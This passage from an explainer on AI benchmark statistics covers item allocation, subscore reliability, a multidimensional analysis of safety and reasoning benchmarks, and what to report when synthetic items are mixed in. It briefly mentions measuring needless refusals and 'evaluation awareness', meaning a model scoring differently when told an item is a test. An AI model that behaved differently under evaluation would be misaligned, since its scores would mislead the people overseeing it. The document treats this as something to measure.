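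To see the downside of a minimum, suppose the company merges its other 39 categories into two and has a budget of 1,000 items. It first gives each category 150 items, then splits the remaining 550 in proportion to traffic.

| Category | Share of traffic | Items, proportional | Items, with minimum | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80% | 800 | 590 | 92% |
| Data questions | 19.9% | 199 | 259 | 80% |
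| Spreadsheet conflicts | 0.1% | 1 | 151 | 70% |

With the minimum, the simple average over the 1,000 items is 85.6%. Reweighting by traffic gives the correct overall rate:

0.80 × 92 + 0.199 × 80 + 0.001 × 70 = 89.6%

The standard error of this weighted score is 1.02 points, compared with 0.95 under proportional allocation. But the standard error for spreadsheet conflicts falls to 3.7 points, whereas the company would have learned almost nothing about them from a single item. A minimum therefore reduces overall precision only slightly when few categories need it. With 40 categories, a minimum of 150 items each would take 6,000 items.

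### Whether the category score adds anything

A category score can be precise without telling a builder much that the overall score doesn't. Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for decades, because schools want separate marks for, say, algebra and geometry from one short exam. They usually start with reliability, or how much of the variation in scores is real. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long from its present reliability *r*:

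new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If 10 items have a reliability of 0.5, then 40 items have 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, and reaching 0.9 takes 90 items. The formula assumes the new items measure the same thing as the old ones. Synthetic items can break that assumption, for example if success on them depends on reading long, tidy messages. Reliability is also lower when the models are close in ability.

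In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test of whether a subscore, the score on one part of an exam, is worth reporting. A subscore passes if it predicts a test taker's true ability on that part better than the total score does. The subscore explains a share of the variation in that ability equal to its reliability. The total score explains a share equal to its own reliability times the squared correlation between true ability on the part and true ability overall.

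Suppose the score on 20 spreadsheet conflicts has a reliability of 0.6, the overall benchmark score has a reliability of 0.95, and the true abilities they measure have a correlation of 0.9. The overall score then explains 0.95 × 0.81, or 77%, of the variation in true ability to handle spreadsheet conflicts, while the conflict score explains only 60%. The overall score is therefore the better guide to which model handles conflicts best. With 80 conflicts, the conflict score's reliability would rise to 0.86, making it the better guide. If the correlation were only 0.6, the overall score would explain 34%, and the conflict score would be the better guide even with 20 conflicts.

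In a 2010 paper, Sandip Sinharay applied Haberman's test to real exams and simulated data and found that subscores often added no value beyond the total score. To add value, a subscore generally needed at least about 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores, corrected for measurement error, below about 0.85. A weighted average of the subscore and the total score, which is similar to partial pooling, added value more often than the subscore alone.

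A subscore that fails Haberman's test can still be worth measuring. The test concerns differences between models, but a company that uses one assistant may need to know how often that assistant fails. If every model handles conflicts badly, the overall score can rank them correctly without revealing the problem.

### What BenchMIRT finds inside benchmarks

With results from many models, researchers can look for distinct abilities without relying on a benchmark's categories. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, uses multidimensional item response theory to estimate several abilities for each model and how strongly success on each question depends on each ability. Ai2 fitted it to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, six on reasoning and ten on safety. Without using the benchmarks' labels, Ai2 found two dominant dimensions,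 which matched safety and general reasoning, and it found them again when it repeated the analysis.

Some questions did not match their label. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, depended much more on general reasoning than on safety. In WildJailbreak, scores on harmful requests followed the safety dimension, while scores on harmless requests, which test for needless refusals, followed reasoning, so averaging the two hides the difference. In HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, questions about copyright were much less connected with safety than the others.

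A second analysis of HarmBench, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), also finds that one score does not describe the whole benchmark, but it could not establish what the additional dimensions represent. Statistical analysis can therefore show that a category mixes several things without showing how to divide it.

These methods could also help with synthetic items. If real and generated spreadsheet conflicts depended on different abilities, the generated ones would be a poor substitute, even if the average scores matched. But the analysis needs results from many models, and 20 real items provide little data for it.

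A rare ability may also fail to appear as a separate dimension because so few questions test it, so finding two dominant dimensions in 16 benchmarks does not mean that models have only two abilities. For a small category, Haberman's calculation is more practical, although it also needs results from a range of models.

### What to report for each category

A category score that combines real and synthetic items depends on more assumptions than an ordinary score, and readers can judge those assumptions only if the builder reports the parts separately. The right-hand column shows what the company might publish, with 95% intervals in brackets. The scores, audit results and filter results are all invented.

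| What to state | Example for spreadsheet conflicts |
|---|---|
| Target population and share of traffic | One month of queries to the office assistant; 0.1% |
| Real items and score | 20 items; 60% (39–78%) |
| Synthetic items and score | 400 items; 80% (76–84%) |
| Seeds and effective number of items | 400 different pairs of files; about 400 |
| Evidence on synthetic bias | 8 points too high on average in 20 other categories, with a standard deviation of 5 |
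| Combined estimate and its assumption | 69% (60–79%), if the bias carries over |
| Answer keys | 3 wrong in an audit of 150 |
| Realism filter | Rejected 2 of 10 held-out real queries |
| Generator, filter and judge models | Names and versions, and whether any is also under test |
| Effect of evaluation awareness | Change in score when a line says that the item is a test |

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends reporting intervals, collecting more samples until they are narrow enough, and claiming a difference between models only when their intervals do not overlap. The last rule is stricter than necessary. Two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the models' scores reaches 2.8 standard errors of the difference, rather than the usual 1.96, and a paired comparison would detect even smaller gaps. Collecting more samples also does not reduce the bias from synthetic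 items.

Some categories, such as the risk categories in *K-Bench*, have no real items. For these, the builder can report only a score on synthetic items, and should label it that way rather than as an estimate of how often models succeed with real users.
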